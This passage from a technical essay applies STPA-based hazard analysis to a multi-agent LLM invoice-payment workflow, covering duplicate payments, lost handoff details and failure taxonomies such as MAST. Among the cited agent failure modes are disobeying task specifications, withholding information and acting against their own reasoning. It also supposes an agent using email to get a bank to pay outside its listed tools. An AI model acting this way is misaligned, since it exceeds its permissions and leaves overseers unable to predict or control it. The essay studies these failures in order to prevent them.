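| Shared authority | Several controllers can take the same action | Two copies of the payment worker can release the same payment |
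| Transfer of authority | One controller hands an authority to another | A deputy takes over approvals while the finance officer is on holiday |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes with circumstances | The approval limit drops from €10,000 to €1,000 during an audit |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | The reviewer agent assigns tasks while the orchestrator is down |
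| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | The orchestrator creates extra matching workers at the end of the month |
| Dynamic connectivity | Who can reach whom changes | The email tool fails, and questions to suppliers stop getting through |

An analyst can check which of the nine on the list occur in a given workflow. The retry has two of them. It adds a second payment worker, which is dynamic membership, and both workers can release the same payment, which is shared authority. The two workers are therefore a good place to look for unsafe combinations.

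### Two payment workers and one invoice

Kopeikin and colleagues define a combination by what each controller does and does not do in a given context. Here the controllers, c1 and c2, are the two copies of the payment worker. Each can check the account (u1) and release the payment (u2). The sign ¬ means that the controller does not take the action, so "¬u1 u2" describes a copy that releases the payment without checking the account.

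In this context, one invoice is due and the supplier's bank details changed that day. Checking the account means verifying it with the supplier, not just comparing it with the records. A copy that checks and gets a bad answer does not release the payment.

Two controllers with two actions each give 16 combinations.

| Row | Copy c1 | Copy c2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬u1 ¬u2 | ¬u1 ¬u2 | H3: nobody pays |
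| 2 | ¬u1 ¬u2 | ¬u1 u2 | H1: nobody checks |
| 3 | ¬u1 ¬u2 | u1 ¬u2 | H3: nobody pays |
| 4 | ¬u1 ¬u2 | u1 u2 | Safe |
| 5 | ¬u1 u2 | ¬u1 ¬u2 | H1: nobody checks |
| 6 | ¬u1 u2 | ¬u1 u2 | H1 and H2: nobody checks, both pay |
| 7 | ¬u1 u2 | u1 ¬u2 | Depends on the order |
| 8 | ¬u1 u2 | u1 u2 | H2: both pay |
| 9 | u1 ¬u2 | ¬u1 ¬u2 | H3: nobody pays |
| 10 | u1 ¬u2 | ¬u1 u2 | Depends on the order |
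| 11 | u1 ¬u2 | u1 ¬u2 | H3: nobody pays |
| 12 | u1 ¬u2 | u1 u2 | Safe |
| 13 | u1 u2 | ¬u1 ¬u2 | Safe |
| 14 | u1 u2 | ¬u1 u2 | H2: both pay |
| 15 | u1 u2 | u1 ¬u2 | Safe |
| 16 | u1 u2 | u1 u2 | H2: both pay |

In four rows (1, 3, 9 and 11), neither copy releases the payment, so the invoice stays unpaid. Six more rows are hazardous because they have a payment but no check (2, 5 and 6) or two payments (6, 8, 14 and 16). Row 6 has both faults.

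Rows 4, 12, 13 and 15 are safe because exactly one copy pays and that copy has checked. In rows 12 and 15 the other copy also checks, which adds a phone call but does no harm.

In the remaining rows, 7 and 10, one copy checks and the other pays. These rows are safe only if the paying copy receives the result of the check before it releases the money. Workers in this workflow exchange messages only with the orchestrator, so the result has to go through the orchestrator. Rows 8 and 14 lead to H2 regardless of order, and they also lead to H1 if the copy that skipped the check pays first.

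Row 16 is the retry described earlier. Each copy does everything its designers wanted from a payment worker, but the row is hazardous. In row 13, copy c2 does nothing about a due invoice. A list for c2 alone would count that as an unsafe control action, but c1 has already handled the invoice.

In some cases in rows 3, 9 and 11, the check exposed a false account. Holding the money is then the right decision, but the supplier is still waiting for it. The company has avoided H1, but H3 remains until it finds the right account.

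The results depend on the context. If the company had paid this invoice the week before, any release would be a duplicate. The 12 rows with at least one release would lead to H2, and the four without one would be safe. If instead the company had verified the bank details years ago and they had not changed since, a missing check would not matter, and all eight rows with a single release would be safe. The analyst therefore needs separate results for each context that changes them, and choosing those contexts takes knowledge of the business.

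The safe rows also depend on releases taking effect. If the bank connection loses the payment in row 13, the invoice stays unpaid even though c1 acted correctly. STPA covers such cases in its fourth step.

### Gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches

Kopeikin's procedure covers four kinds of authority problems in teams: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. The two copies can illustrate all four.

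A gap occurs when no copy does something that the situation requires. In row 1 neither copy pays, and in row 2 neither checks. Both copies already have the authority to do these things, so giving them more would not help. A gap can arise when each copy has been told that another is working on the invoice and leaves the job to it.

An overlap is the reverse: two controllers both do something that only one should do. Rows 6, 8, 14 and 16 are overlaps in releasing the payment. Whether an overlap is hazardous depends on the action. Overlap in checking is harmless here, and in other workflows it may be the reason for having a second agent.

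In the retry, the orchestrator meant to transfer the invoice from c1 to c2, but it gave c2 the authority without taking it away from c1, so their authority overlapped. The same transfer could have produced a gap. Suppose the orchestrator stops c1 just before c1 releases the payment, and tells c2 in a note that c1 was "processing the payment". If c2 reads this as "paid", it will leave the invoice unpaid. The analyst should therefore check every transfer for periods when both controllers hold the authority and for periods when neither does.

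A mismatch occurs when one controller's authority does not fit with what another controller knows or is responsible for. In row 7, c1 has used its authority to pay while c2 has the knowledge that would justify the payment. The fraud in the first section also had a mismatch, because the records worker could change an account for which the payment worker was responsible. Written as a combination, the fraud looks like this:

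> When the notice is forged, the records worker stores the new account and the payment worker releases the payment, but neither gets the account confirmed (H1).

This combination consists of two actions and a confirmation that nobody makes. An analyst who recorded only what the agents did would list two harmless actions and could not explain the loss. The table therefore has to include the missing confirmation, even though no agent's instructions mention it.

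### When the order of actions matters

A table of actions that controllers do or do not take contains nothing about time. Kopeikin and colleagues use another table for that, in which S(u) is the start of an action and E(u) is its end. Each row places the start or end of one controller's action before the start or end of the other's. With u1 for c1 and u2 for c2, there are four such rows, and swapping the actions gives four more:

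| Row | Event at c1 | Comes before this event at c2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S(u1) | S(u2) |
| 2 | S(u1) | E(u2) |
| 3 | E(u1) | S(u2) |
| 4 | E(u1) | E(u2) |
| 5 | S(u2) | S(u1) |
| 6 | S(u2) | E(u1) |
| 7 | E(u2) | S(u1) |
| 8 | E(u2) | E(u1) |

When copy c1 checks the account and copy c2 releases the payment, row 3 describes the safe order, in which the check ends before the release starts. Row 6 can describe the opposite arrangement, where c1 releases the payment and c2 checks the account. If c1 starts the release before c2 finishes checking, the payment may go to an unverified account.

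The order in which two different workers act can also make an action hazardous. Suppose the company makes a hasty repair after the fraud. The records worker still records a new account number as soon as a notice arrives, but then asks an employee to phone the supplier. The change starts when the worker writes the number and ends when it stores the supplier's confirmation. If the supplier denies the change, the worker restores the old number.

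One morning it goes as follows:

- 10:00. A forged notice arrives, and the records worker writes the new account number.
- 10:10. The orchestrator draws up a proposal for a due invoice from the same supplier, using the number in the records.
- 10:15. The payment worker compares the proposal with the records, finds that the numbers agree and releases the payment.
- 10:40. The staff member reaches the supplier, who says that it has not changed banks. The records worker restores the old number.

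The records worker did its job, and the records were correct by 10:45, but the payment went out during the change, when the records held an unverified account. In the form that Kopeikin and colleagues use, the unsafe combination is that the payment worker starts the release before the records worker ends the change, when the change has already begun (H1).

The last clause is necessary because a payment that started at 9:00 also started before the change ended, but it went to the old, verified account. The hazard occurs only when the payment starts after the change starts and before it ends.

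| When the payment starts | Account on the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change starts | The old one, already verified | Safe |
| After the change starts and before it ends | The new one, unverified | H1 |
| After the change starts and before it ends | The old one, from a proposal drawn up earlier | The numbers differ and the worker stops the payment; H3 if nobody tries again |
| After the change ends | Whichever one the supplier confirmed | Safe |

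A table without times cannot distinguish these cases. In both cases where a payment goes out after the notice has arrived, the records worker makes its change and the payment worker pays, so both cases belong in the same row.

Analysts of agent workflows have to define the end of an action strictly, because an agent can describe a task as finished when only part of it is. A records worker might report "details updated" at 10:00, when it has written the number but nobody has phoned the supplier. If the analyst treats that report as the end of the change, a payment at 10:15 looks safe. It is better to tie each start and end to an event that ordinary software records, such as a call to the bank connection or a stored confirmation.

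### Reducing the number of combinations

Each action in a combination is either taken or not, so every additional action doubles the number of rows. With *n* controllers and *m* actions each, there are 2 to the power *nm* combinations. Two copies with two actions each give 2⁴, or 16. If each of the company's five agents had three actions, there would be 2¹⁵, or 32,768. At a minute per row, examining these for a single context, without considering the order of actions, would take 546 hours, or almost 14 working weeks. Examining the same 15 actions one at a time, for four types of unsafe control action each, would mean 60 questions.

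Kopeikin's algorithm handles this growth by using more general descriptions of the combinations, and it automates part of the search. The two copies of the payment worker are a small example of why abstraction saves work.

The analyst can reduce the 16 rows to six groups by recording how many copies release the payment and whether any copy checks the account, rather than what each copy does.

| Releases | Nobody checks | At least one copy checks |
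|---|---|---|
| None | H3 (row 1) | H3 (rows 3, 9, 11) |
| One | H1 (rows 2, 5) | Mixed (rows 4, 7, 10, 12, 13, 15) |
| Two | H1 and H2 (row 6) | H2 (rows 8, 14, 16) |

Every row within each of five groups has the same result for the main hazard, so the analyst can settle each group with one judgement. Only the group with one release and at least one check needs a closer look. In four of its rows, the copy that paid also checked, so the combination is safe. The other two rows go to the table of orderings.

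Grouping saves more work as the number of copies grows. If a faulty retry rule started ten payment workers for one invoice, there would be 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. The six groups and their results would stay the same, except that "two" would become "two or more". The analyst would not need to know the number of copies, which is useful when the orchestrator sets it during the run.

Abstraction works only if the questions separate the safe cases from the hazardous ones. An analyst who asked only whether the team had checked the account and paid once would class rows 7 and 10 as safe and miss a payment sent before the check was finished. As a precaution, the analyst can write out a few full rows from every group and compare their results. If the results differ, the group needs another question.

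The analyst can also reasonably limit the combinations to actions that affect the same thing, such as one invoice or one supplier's record, but connections between actions can be indirect. For instance, an update to a supplier's phone number belongs in the same table as a payment, because the company verifies accounts by phoning that number. To help find these connections, the analyst can follow the arrows in the control structure from each action to the hazards it can reach.

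A short program can generate every row of a table, but deciding which rows are hazardous takes someone who knows, for example, that calling a supplier twice is a small nuisance while paying one twice loses money.

### What the method has found so far

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the method is better, because Kopeikin invented it, and analyzing a complicated system a second time often reveals something new with any method. A stronger test would have separate teams analyze the same system, some using STPA-Teaming and some using STPA alone, and would compare their findings and the hours they spent.

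Bishop (2024), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, applied the extension to an early system concept. Laser links between aircraft need a clear line of sight and precise pointing, and the atmosphere can weaken them, so the aircraft have to coordinate continuously to stay connected. Bishop analyzed how communication could be lost, found scenarios with flawed coordination between controllers as well as scenarios with failed components, and turned the results into design recommendations. Her thesis shows that someone other than the inventor can apply the method, although she wrote it in the same MIT department as the inventor and under the same supervisor, Leveson.

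There is no comparable evidence for language-model agents. A search for STPA-Teaming by name, up to October 2026, found no published use of it with them. The published work uses ordinary STPA. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to coding agents, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The developers of those systems had not described in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

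Nothing in the tables is specific to aircraft. Two payments for one invoice are a double payment whether clerks or language models make them, and the count of 16 combinations follows from arithmetic. No one has yet tested whether analysts who use the tables on agents find hazards they would otherwise miss, or whether those hazards justify the extra work.

Unsafe combinations are also likely to be harder to find for agents than for aircraft, because a table of combinations covers only the actions the analyst has listed, and an agent with a general tool can act in ways nobody listed. Suppose the payment worker can send email, and the bank connection is down on the day an invoice is due. The worker might email a bank clerk to ask for a manual transfer, then release the payment itself when the connection returns. The company pays twice even though only one copy of the worker is running, and the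 table has no row for what happened. Listing actions by their effect partly solves this. If u2 means "cause the bank to pay this invoice" by any route, the email counts as a release, and the analyst has a reason to ask which of the worker's tools could have that effect.

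## Tracing failures at handoffs to their causes

Releasing a payment while the records worker is still changing the account is an unsafe combination. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst asks why the agents would do this and writes down each answer as a loss scenario. Many of the causes are in the handoffs between agents, because an agent that did not observe an event has only the information another agent passed on about it.

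### Three words lost in a summary

Suppose the company improves its hasty repair. The records worker still stores a new account number as soon as a notice arrives and asks a staff member to phone the supplier. Now the records worker must also report whether the supplier has confirmed the change, and the payment worker must hold any payment whose task message describes the account as unconfirmed. Then another forged notice arrives in the packaging supplier's name.

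- Monday, 10:00. The records worker stores the new number and reports to the orchestrator: "Bank details changed, not yet confirmed."
- Monday, 15:00. The orchestrator has handled several hundred messages and is running out of room in its input. It replaces the older messages with a summary, in which the report becomes "Bank details changed."
- Tuesday, 9:00. An invoice from the supplier falls due. The orchestrator draws up a proposal with the new account number, and the reviewer agent passes it. The orchestrator sends it to the payment worker with the note "Bank details changed."
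- Tuesday, 9:05. The payment worker finds nothing in the message about an unconfirmed account. The number on the proposal agrees with the records, so it releases the payment.
- Tuesday, 11:00. The member of staff reaches the supplier, who has not changed banks.

No agent disobeyed an instruction, and the summary was true, since the bank details had changed. On Monday afternoon, with no invoice due, the orchestrator had little reason to treat the other three words as important. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in agents that diagnose faults in computer services. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent has to summarise its findings before it knows which matter.

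### Five questions for each handoff

The analyst takes the chain one handoff at a time and asks the same five questions about each.

| Question | Records worker to orchestrator | Orchestrator to payment worker |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sender send? | "Bank details changed, not yet confirmed" | The proposal and "Bank details changed" |
| What did it leave out? | Who would phone the supplier, and by when | "Not yet confirmed" |
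| What did the receiver take it to mean? | The update is finished | The new account is good |
| Did the receiver confirm receipt? | No | It reported "paid", after the money had gone |
| Who held authority meanwhile? | The records worker could restore the old number, but could not stop a payment | The payment worker could stop the payment, but did not know that it should |

The left-hand column shows that the problem began before the summary. The records worker returned its report as the answer to a task, "update this supplier's details", and an orchestrator naturally files an answered task as done. A report that named the person making the call and gave a deadline would have looked more like an unfinished task.

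To find out how a receiving agent interpreted a message, the analyst reads the agent's instructions and looks at what it did next. Asking the agent is less reliable, because its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the payment.

Software often acknowledges a message automatically, which shows only that the message arrived. Pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instruction aloud so that the controller can hear any mistake. If the payment worker had replied "I will pay the new account, which the supplier has confirmed", an agent with the correct information could have objected. The orchestrator no longer had that information, so the reply would have had to reach the records worker.

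Transfers of authority can leave gaps and overlaps, as happened with the two copies of the payment worker. Here nobody transferred any authority, and the problem was a mismatch between knowledge and authority. For 20 hours, from the orchestrator's summary to the phone call, none of the people or agents who knew that the account was unconfirmed had the power to hold a payment.

### Writing the loss scenarios

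The analyst uses the answers to build loss scenarios. Thomas (2024), who co-wrote the STPA handbook, sorts scenarios into four classes by where the fault lies in the control loop, in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*. The table applies these classes to one unsafe outcome, a payment to an account that nobody has confirmed (H1).

| Where the fault lies | What happens | With invoices |
|---|---|---|
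| Controller | The feedback is right, but the controller still takes the unsafe action | The message says "not yet confirmed", but the payment worker pays because the invoice is also marked urgent |
| Feedback | The feedback is wrong, late or missing | The message says only "Bank details changed" |
| Path of the command | The controller decides correctly, but the command does not arrive as sent | The payment worker cancels the payment, and the bank connection loses the cancellation |
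| Controlled process | The command arrives, but the process does something else | The bank receives the cancellation and completes the transfer anyway |

Tuesday's payment belongs in the feedback row, which is also a sensible row to check first for agents in general. When Jha and colleagues traced failed diagnoses, they often found that the evidence had never entered the model's input. They seldom found that the model had ignored evidence it was given. Their agents worked alone on computer faults, so the proportions may differ for agents in a team.

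"The feedback was missing" is only the start of an explanation. The incomplete message came from the orchestrator, so the orchestrator took an unsafe control action of its own: it assigned a payment without the status of the account when the account was unconfirmed (H1). Thomas advises analysts to add such an action to the list from the third step and examine it in the same way. The orchestrator's own feedback had been right, because the records worker's report contained the three words. The fault therefore lay in the controller, and the analyst asks why it would make this decision. Thomas suggests several places to look:

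- Responsibilities. The orchestrator is responsible for getting invoices paid on time, and nobody made it responsible for the status of accounts.
- Control algorithm. Its instructions tell it to shorten its history when the input is nearly full, and to keep only the outcome of each finished task.
- Process model. It counts the change of details as finished.
- Interpretation of inputs. It treats any reply to a task as a sign that the task is complete.
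- Other inputs. A reminder from the supplier's agent mentions the new account, which makes the change look settled.

Each answer leads to a different scenario and possibly to a different repair. One of them, written out in full, reads:

> The payment worker pays an unconfirmed account (H1) because the orchestrator's message does not mention that the account is unconfirmed. The orchestrator dropped that detail when it shortened its history, because it keeps only the outcome of finished tasks and had counted the change as finished.

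Thomas also lists the ways a process model can go wrong. The controller may never update it, update it wrongly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon. The model may also start with a default that is false until feedback corrects it. The payment worker had such a default. Its instructions mentioned only accounts described as unconfirmed, so it treated an account as confirmed when the summary didn't mention confirmation. With the opposite default, the worker would have responded to the same summary by delaying a payment (H3) instead of sending money to a thief.

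A late update can cause harm even when the notice is genuine. Suppose the supplier confirms the change on Tuesday, but the confirmation goes only to the records worker. A payment worker holding the invoice has no way to learn that it may pay, so the invoice becomes overdue (H3).

Thomas recommends writing a few broad scenarios first, then looking for solutions, and adding detail only where none turns up. He reports that eight years of trials in fields including nuclear power, aviation and software always produced scenarios that people had overlooked. He gives no counts, and he concedes that the approach takes longer to teach and that nobody is sure whether it takes longer to use.

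### STPA-Coordination

Two agents can coordinate badly even when every message arrives intact, for instance if each expects the other to arrange a phone call. Johnson's 2017 MIT doctoral thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, extended STPA to look for such problems. His version, STPA-Coordination, adds steps in which the analyst asks how coordination between interdependent decision-makers could lead to unsafe control. To guide the search, it provides four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination depends on. Leveson supervised both this thesis and Kopeikin's, which presented STPA-Teaming seven years later.

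Authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding are among the elements. Each can become a question about the change of bank details.

| Element | Question |
|---|---|
| Authority | Who may hold a payment while the company is confirming an account, and do the other agents know? |
| Communication | Can a warning from the records worker reach the payment worker with its wording intact? |
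| Feedback | Does the records worker find out whether anyone acted on its warning? |
| Predictability | Can the records worker anticipate that the orchestrator will propose a payment before the phone call? |
| Common understanding | Do all the agents mean the same thing by "changed"? |

Unlike the message-by-message questions, the predictability question reveals that the records worker has no information about when invoices fall due, so it cannot predict that a phone call on Tuesday will be too late.

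Johnson tried the method on the integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations. It gave insight into hazardous coordination that the official hazard analysis lacked, and led to further recommendations. He also adapted CAST, a companion method for investigating past accidents, and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq. That analysis identified influences on the accident and recommendations beyond those in the government's reports. Both comparisons are weak evidence for the same reasons as Kopeikin's test of STPA-Teaming.

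Later work has kept to military aviation. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, applied the method to teams of people and autonomous machines. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, used it on a five-day Norwegian course for drone operators, each of whom managed up to three drones. They found breakdowns in all nine elements. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a remark from a peer, particularly when they were switching roles. An analyst uses a dashed arrow to mark the same confusion in an agent workflow. Alerts such as "new detection" also came so often that operators missed some or responded late, much as a busy orchestrator misses a detail among hundreds of messages.

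Stensrud and colleagues say the method achieves a completeness that ad hoc analysis could not, but they did not run an ad hoc analysis to compare. Their detailed results also come from examination sessions on a single day. The study is still useful because the breakdowns came from observed sessions rather than an analyst's imagination.

### What failed runs look like

Analysts can also draw on records of agent teams that failed. The best-known collection is from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks working on programming, mathematics and general office-style tasks. The frameworks failed 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but the rates are not comparable because the tasks differed.

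Six experts first read about 150 traces from five of the frameworks, without a predefined list of failures, and named the failures they found. This took each expert more than 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they had 14 failure modes in three categories. These make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

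| Category | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
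| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In the final rounds, the annotators' agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77 on the same scale. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of its labels was wrong by their standard. The shares in the table are therefore estimates, and small ones such as 0.85% deserve little weight.

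One of the traces closely resembles the case of the lost words. An agent that operated a phone service had the required username format but did not pass it to the supervisor agent. The supervisor did not request it and kept supplying the wrong username, so the logins kept failing and the task eventually failed. The five questions apply here too. The sender left out the format, and the receiver treated its own username as acceptable.

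Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. One agent had been ending conversations without the agreement of the chief executive agent. Clarifying the roles and giving the chief executive the last word raised task success by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%. The language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the design. Many tasks still failed, and the researchers expect reliable systems to need deeper redesign.

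The collection counts a run as a failure if the agents do not achieve their task, so it can miss hazards in runs where they do. A simple check of task completion would record Tuesday morning's run as a success, because the agents were asked to pay a due invoice and paid it.

### Whether newer models fail in the same way

The MAST study used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures. Their comparisons show that both the model and the framework affect the number of failures. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in MAST's first two categories but 1.56 times as many in verification.

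Researchers still use the taxonomy with later models. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, a 2026 study of adaptive agent teams, applies it to teams that run on GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Jha and colleagues, whose tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, used it to describe agents that abandoned plans and repeated tool calls, so the old failure modes have not disappeared. Their best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the right diagnosis in at least one attempt in 89% of scenarios, but in a majority of attempts in only 74%, so a workflow that succeeds in one test may fail in the next. None of these studies measured how common each mode is in teams that run on the strongest models of late 2026, so the 2025 shares can't be taken as current rates.

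### Errors in single messages

MAST describes whole runs, while *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks at individual handoffs. Annotators read 824 execution logs message by message and sorted the errors into four types. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.84.

| Type | Share | Meaning | With invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | A wrong fact, value or format passes as correct | A digit in an account number changes on the way |
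| Data gap | 29.1% | The message lacks a detail the receiver needs | "Not yet confirmed" is missing |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | Sender and receiver use the same words for different things, or different words for the same thing | "The supplier's account" means the old number to one agent and the new number to another |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | The task goes to an agent that cannot do it | The matching worker, which sees only purchase orders, has to judge whether a notice is genuine |

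*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a real case of referential drift from the validation of a multi-agent analytics platform for industry. The agents could call one piece of equipment "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". Each name was reasonable on its own, but nothing ensured that two agents were using the same version of the definitions. In the invoice workflow, if one agent identified suppliers by trading name and another by registered name, they could create two records for one firm, and a correction to one would not change the other.

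Missing information makes up 29.1% of the errors that Lin and colleagues counted, while withholding information is under 1% in MAST. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two classifications label errors. In MAST, the three lost words could count as lost history, as withheld information, or as the payment worker's failure to ask. Cemri and colleagues warn that missing information can have any of several root causes. The loss scenario records the whole causal chain, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one label.

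Lin and colleagues also built a remedy called AgentAsk. This model reads each message at a handoff and decides whether to ask a question and, if so, whom and what to ask. They trained it first on examples from a stronger model, then by rewarding questions that resolved the issue and penalising frequent ones. Across five benchmarks, it raised accuracy by up to 4.69% and added less than 10% to both delay and cost.

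It matters which agent is asked. On Tuesday, asking the orchestrator whether the supplier had confirmed the account would have been useless, because the orchestrator's summary no longer contained the answer, but the records worker still had it. The modest gain in accuracy suggests that many failed runs have causes that a question at the handoff does not remove.

### When agents debate

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. They used these to build a taxonomy with six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence.

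A language model did most of the sorting. To test the taxonomy, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, at first in their own words and without having seen it. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. This high rate is unsurprising, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative.

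| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Agents reasoned badly as often in successful debates as in failed ones. The debates differed in what happened after the agents read each other's answers. Giving agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts, but increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

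Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest models available. They also caution that their debates do not cover agents that interact mainly through files, memory and tools. The agents in the invoice workflow interact this way, so the finding on early agreement applies most directly to additions to the workflow, such as a panel of reviewer agents that vote on a proposal.

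### Matching the observed failures to the control structure

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that most methods for diagnosing failed runs work from traces and leave out who communicates with whom. A trace of Tuesday's payment would show that the payment worker never received the words "not yet confirmed". The control structure shows that those words could have reached it only through the orchestrator, because no arrow leads from the records worker to the payment worker.

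*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) ties the three MAST categories to three places in a workflow: the specifications each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the result. The analyst needs a more exact location for a loss scenario, and the table gives a likely one for many of the observed failure modes. The table leaves out failed verification, which involves the loops between agents and their reviewers.

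| Observed mode | Likely cause in the control structure | With invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | No feedback that a step is finished | The orchestrator assigns a payment again because no report of the first one arrived (H2) |
| Not knowing when to stop | A control algorithm without a stopping rule | The orchestrator keeps questioning the supplier's agent until the invoice is overdue (H3) |
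| Disobeying the task specification | Conflicting commands, or a command too vague to follow | Staff tell the matching worker to be thorough, and the orchestrator tells it to be quick |
| Not asking for clarification | No arrow for questions, or a default that fills the gap | The payment worker treats silence as confirmation (H1) |
| Data gap, lost history | Feedback that is missing, or that the process model does not retain | The summary omits "not yet confirmed" (H1) |
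| Referential drift | Process models that disagree | Two agents mean different accounts by "the supplier's account" (H1) |
| Signal corruption | Wrong feedback | The proposal carries a wrong digit (H1) |
| Capability gap | A responsibility without the feedback or tools to meet it | The matching worker has to judge a notice it cannot check (H1) |

Some of these modes, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, describe what an agent did but not why, so an analyst who identifies one still has to find its cause. These two modes are unsafe control actions, so they are also useful as prompts in the third step.

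The table omits two common failure modes because they fit it poorly. An agent may reason that it should hold a payment and then release it, or it may drift from its task into something irrelevant. Together these modes make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST. STPA can place both inside the controller, but the diagram does not explain them, because they can occur even when the feedback is right and no arrow is missing. The analyst therefore has to assume that the agent will sometimes act this way and look for controls outside the agent that limit the damage.

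Early agreement in a debate is awkward for a different reason. It is a property of the group, and no single controller commands it. The diagram can show that the agents receive feedback only from one another, which may explain the early agreement, and the benefit of a search tool is consistent with that explanation. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with agents that estimated probabilities. In one case the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which the paper could not match cleanly to any single MAST mode.

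The match is even weaker when agents have different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its own list of failures with MAST and finds that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps have no counterpart when each agent keeps its own context, because they depend on a shared process. Those three account for about 21% of the failures in MAST. Other failures occur only when agents have different owners, such as when no other agent discovers what one agent can do. For example, the supplier's agent might be able to provide a signed confirmation of its bank details, but if nobody at the company knows this, the analyst has no reason to draw an arrow for that confirmation.

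## Estimating how far an error spreads

STPA lists loss scenarios without giving their probabilities. That suits a worst-case method, since a scenario belongs on the list however rarely it occurs. But a company with a hundred scenarios has to decide which to deal with first and where to put its checks, and rough numbers can help with both.

### If every handoff were independent

Suppose each handoff is correct 98% of the time and errors at different handoffs are independent. A run with 20 handoffs then has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of being free of errors. About one run in three contains an error, even though each handoff looks reliable on its own. For 95% of runs to be free of errors, each handoff would have to be correct 99.74% of the time.

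An ordinary invoice in the running example takes seven handoffs: to the orchestrator, to the matching worker and back, to the reviewer agent and back, to the payment worker, and to the bank connection. If each handoff is error-free 98% of the time, 87% of invoices get through without an error. Suppose the company can add only one check, which catches nine errors in ten. Placing it just before the payment cuts the share of runs with an uncaught error from 13% to 1.3%, while placing it right after the first handoff cuts the share only to 11.6%, because most errors happen later.

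The late check must still be able to recognise the error, which the payment worker's check in the fraud could not do.

Real errors are not independent. After the orchestrator left the words "not yet confirmed" out of its summary, later agents accurately passed on the misleading message, so their handoffs were not independent chances for error. Agents that run on the same language model may also misread the same invoice. A receiving agent can also change what it gets. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the receiver passes on an error, corrects it, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A single percentage therefore can't describe the receiver's reliability, which depends on the message and how the receiver responds to it.

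If each of 20 handoffs is free of errors in 98% of runs, and the errors are not assumed to be independent, anywhere from 60% to 98% of runs could be free of errors. The share is 60% if no two errors ever occur in the same run, and 98% if the errors always occur together.

### A model of one false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow one false claim through a group of agents, much as epidemiologists follow an infection, instead of assuming that each handoff fails separately. An agent adopts the claim when its output states it or relies on it. For example, if the false claim is "the new account belongs to the supplier", a payment worker that pays the new account has adopted the claim, even if its output never mentions who owns the account.

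The model has four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
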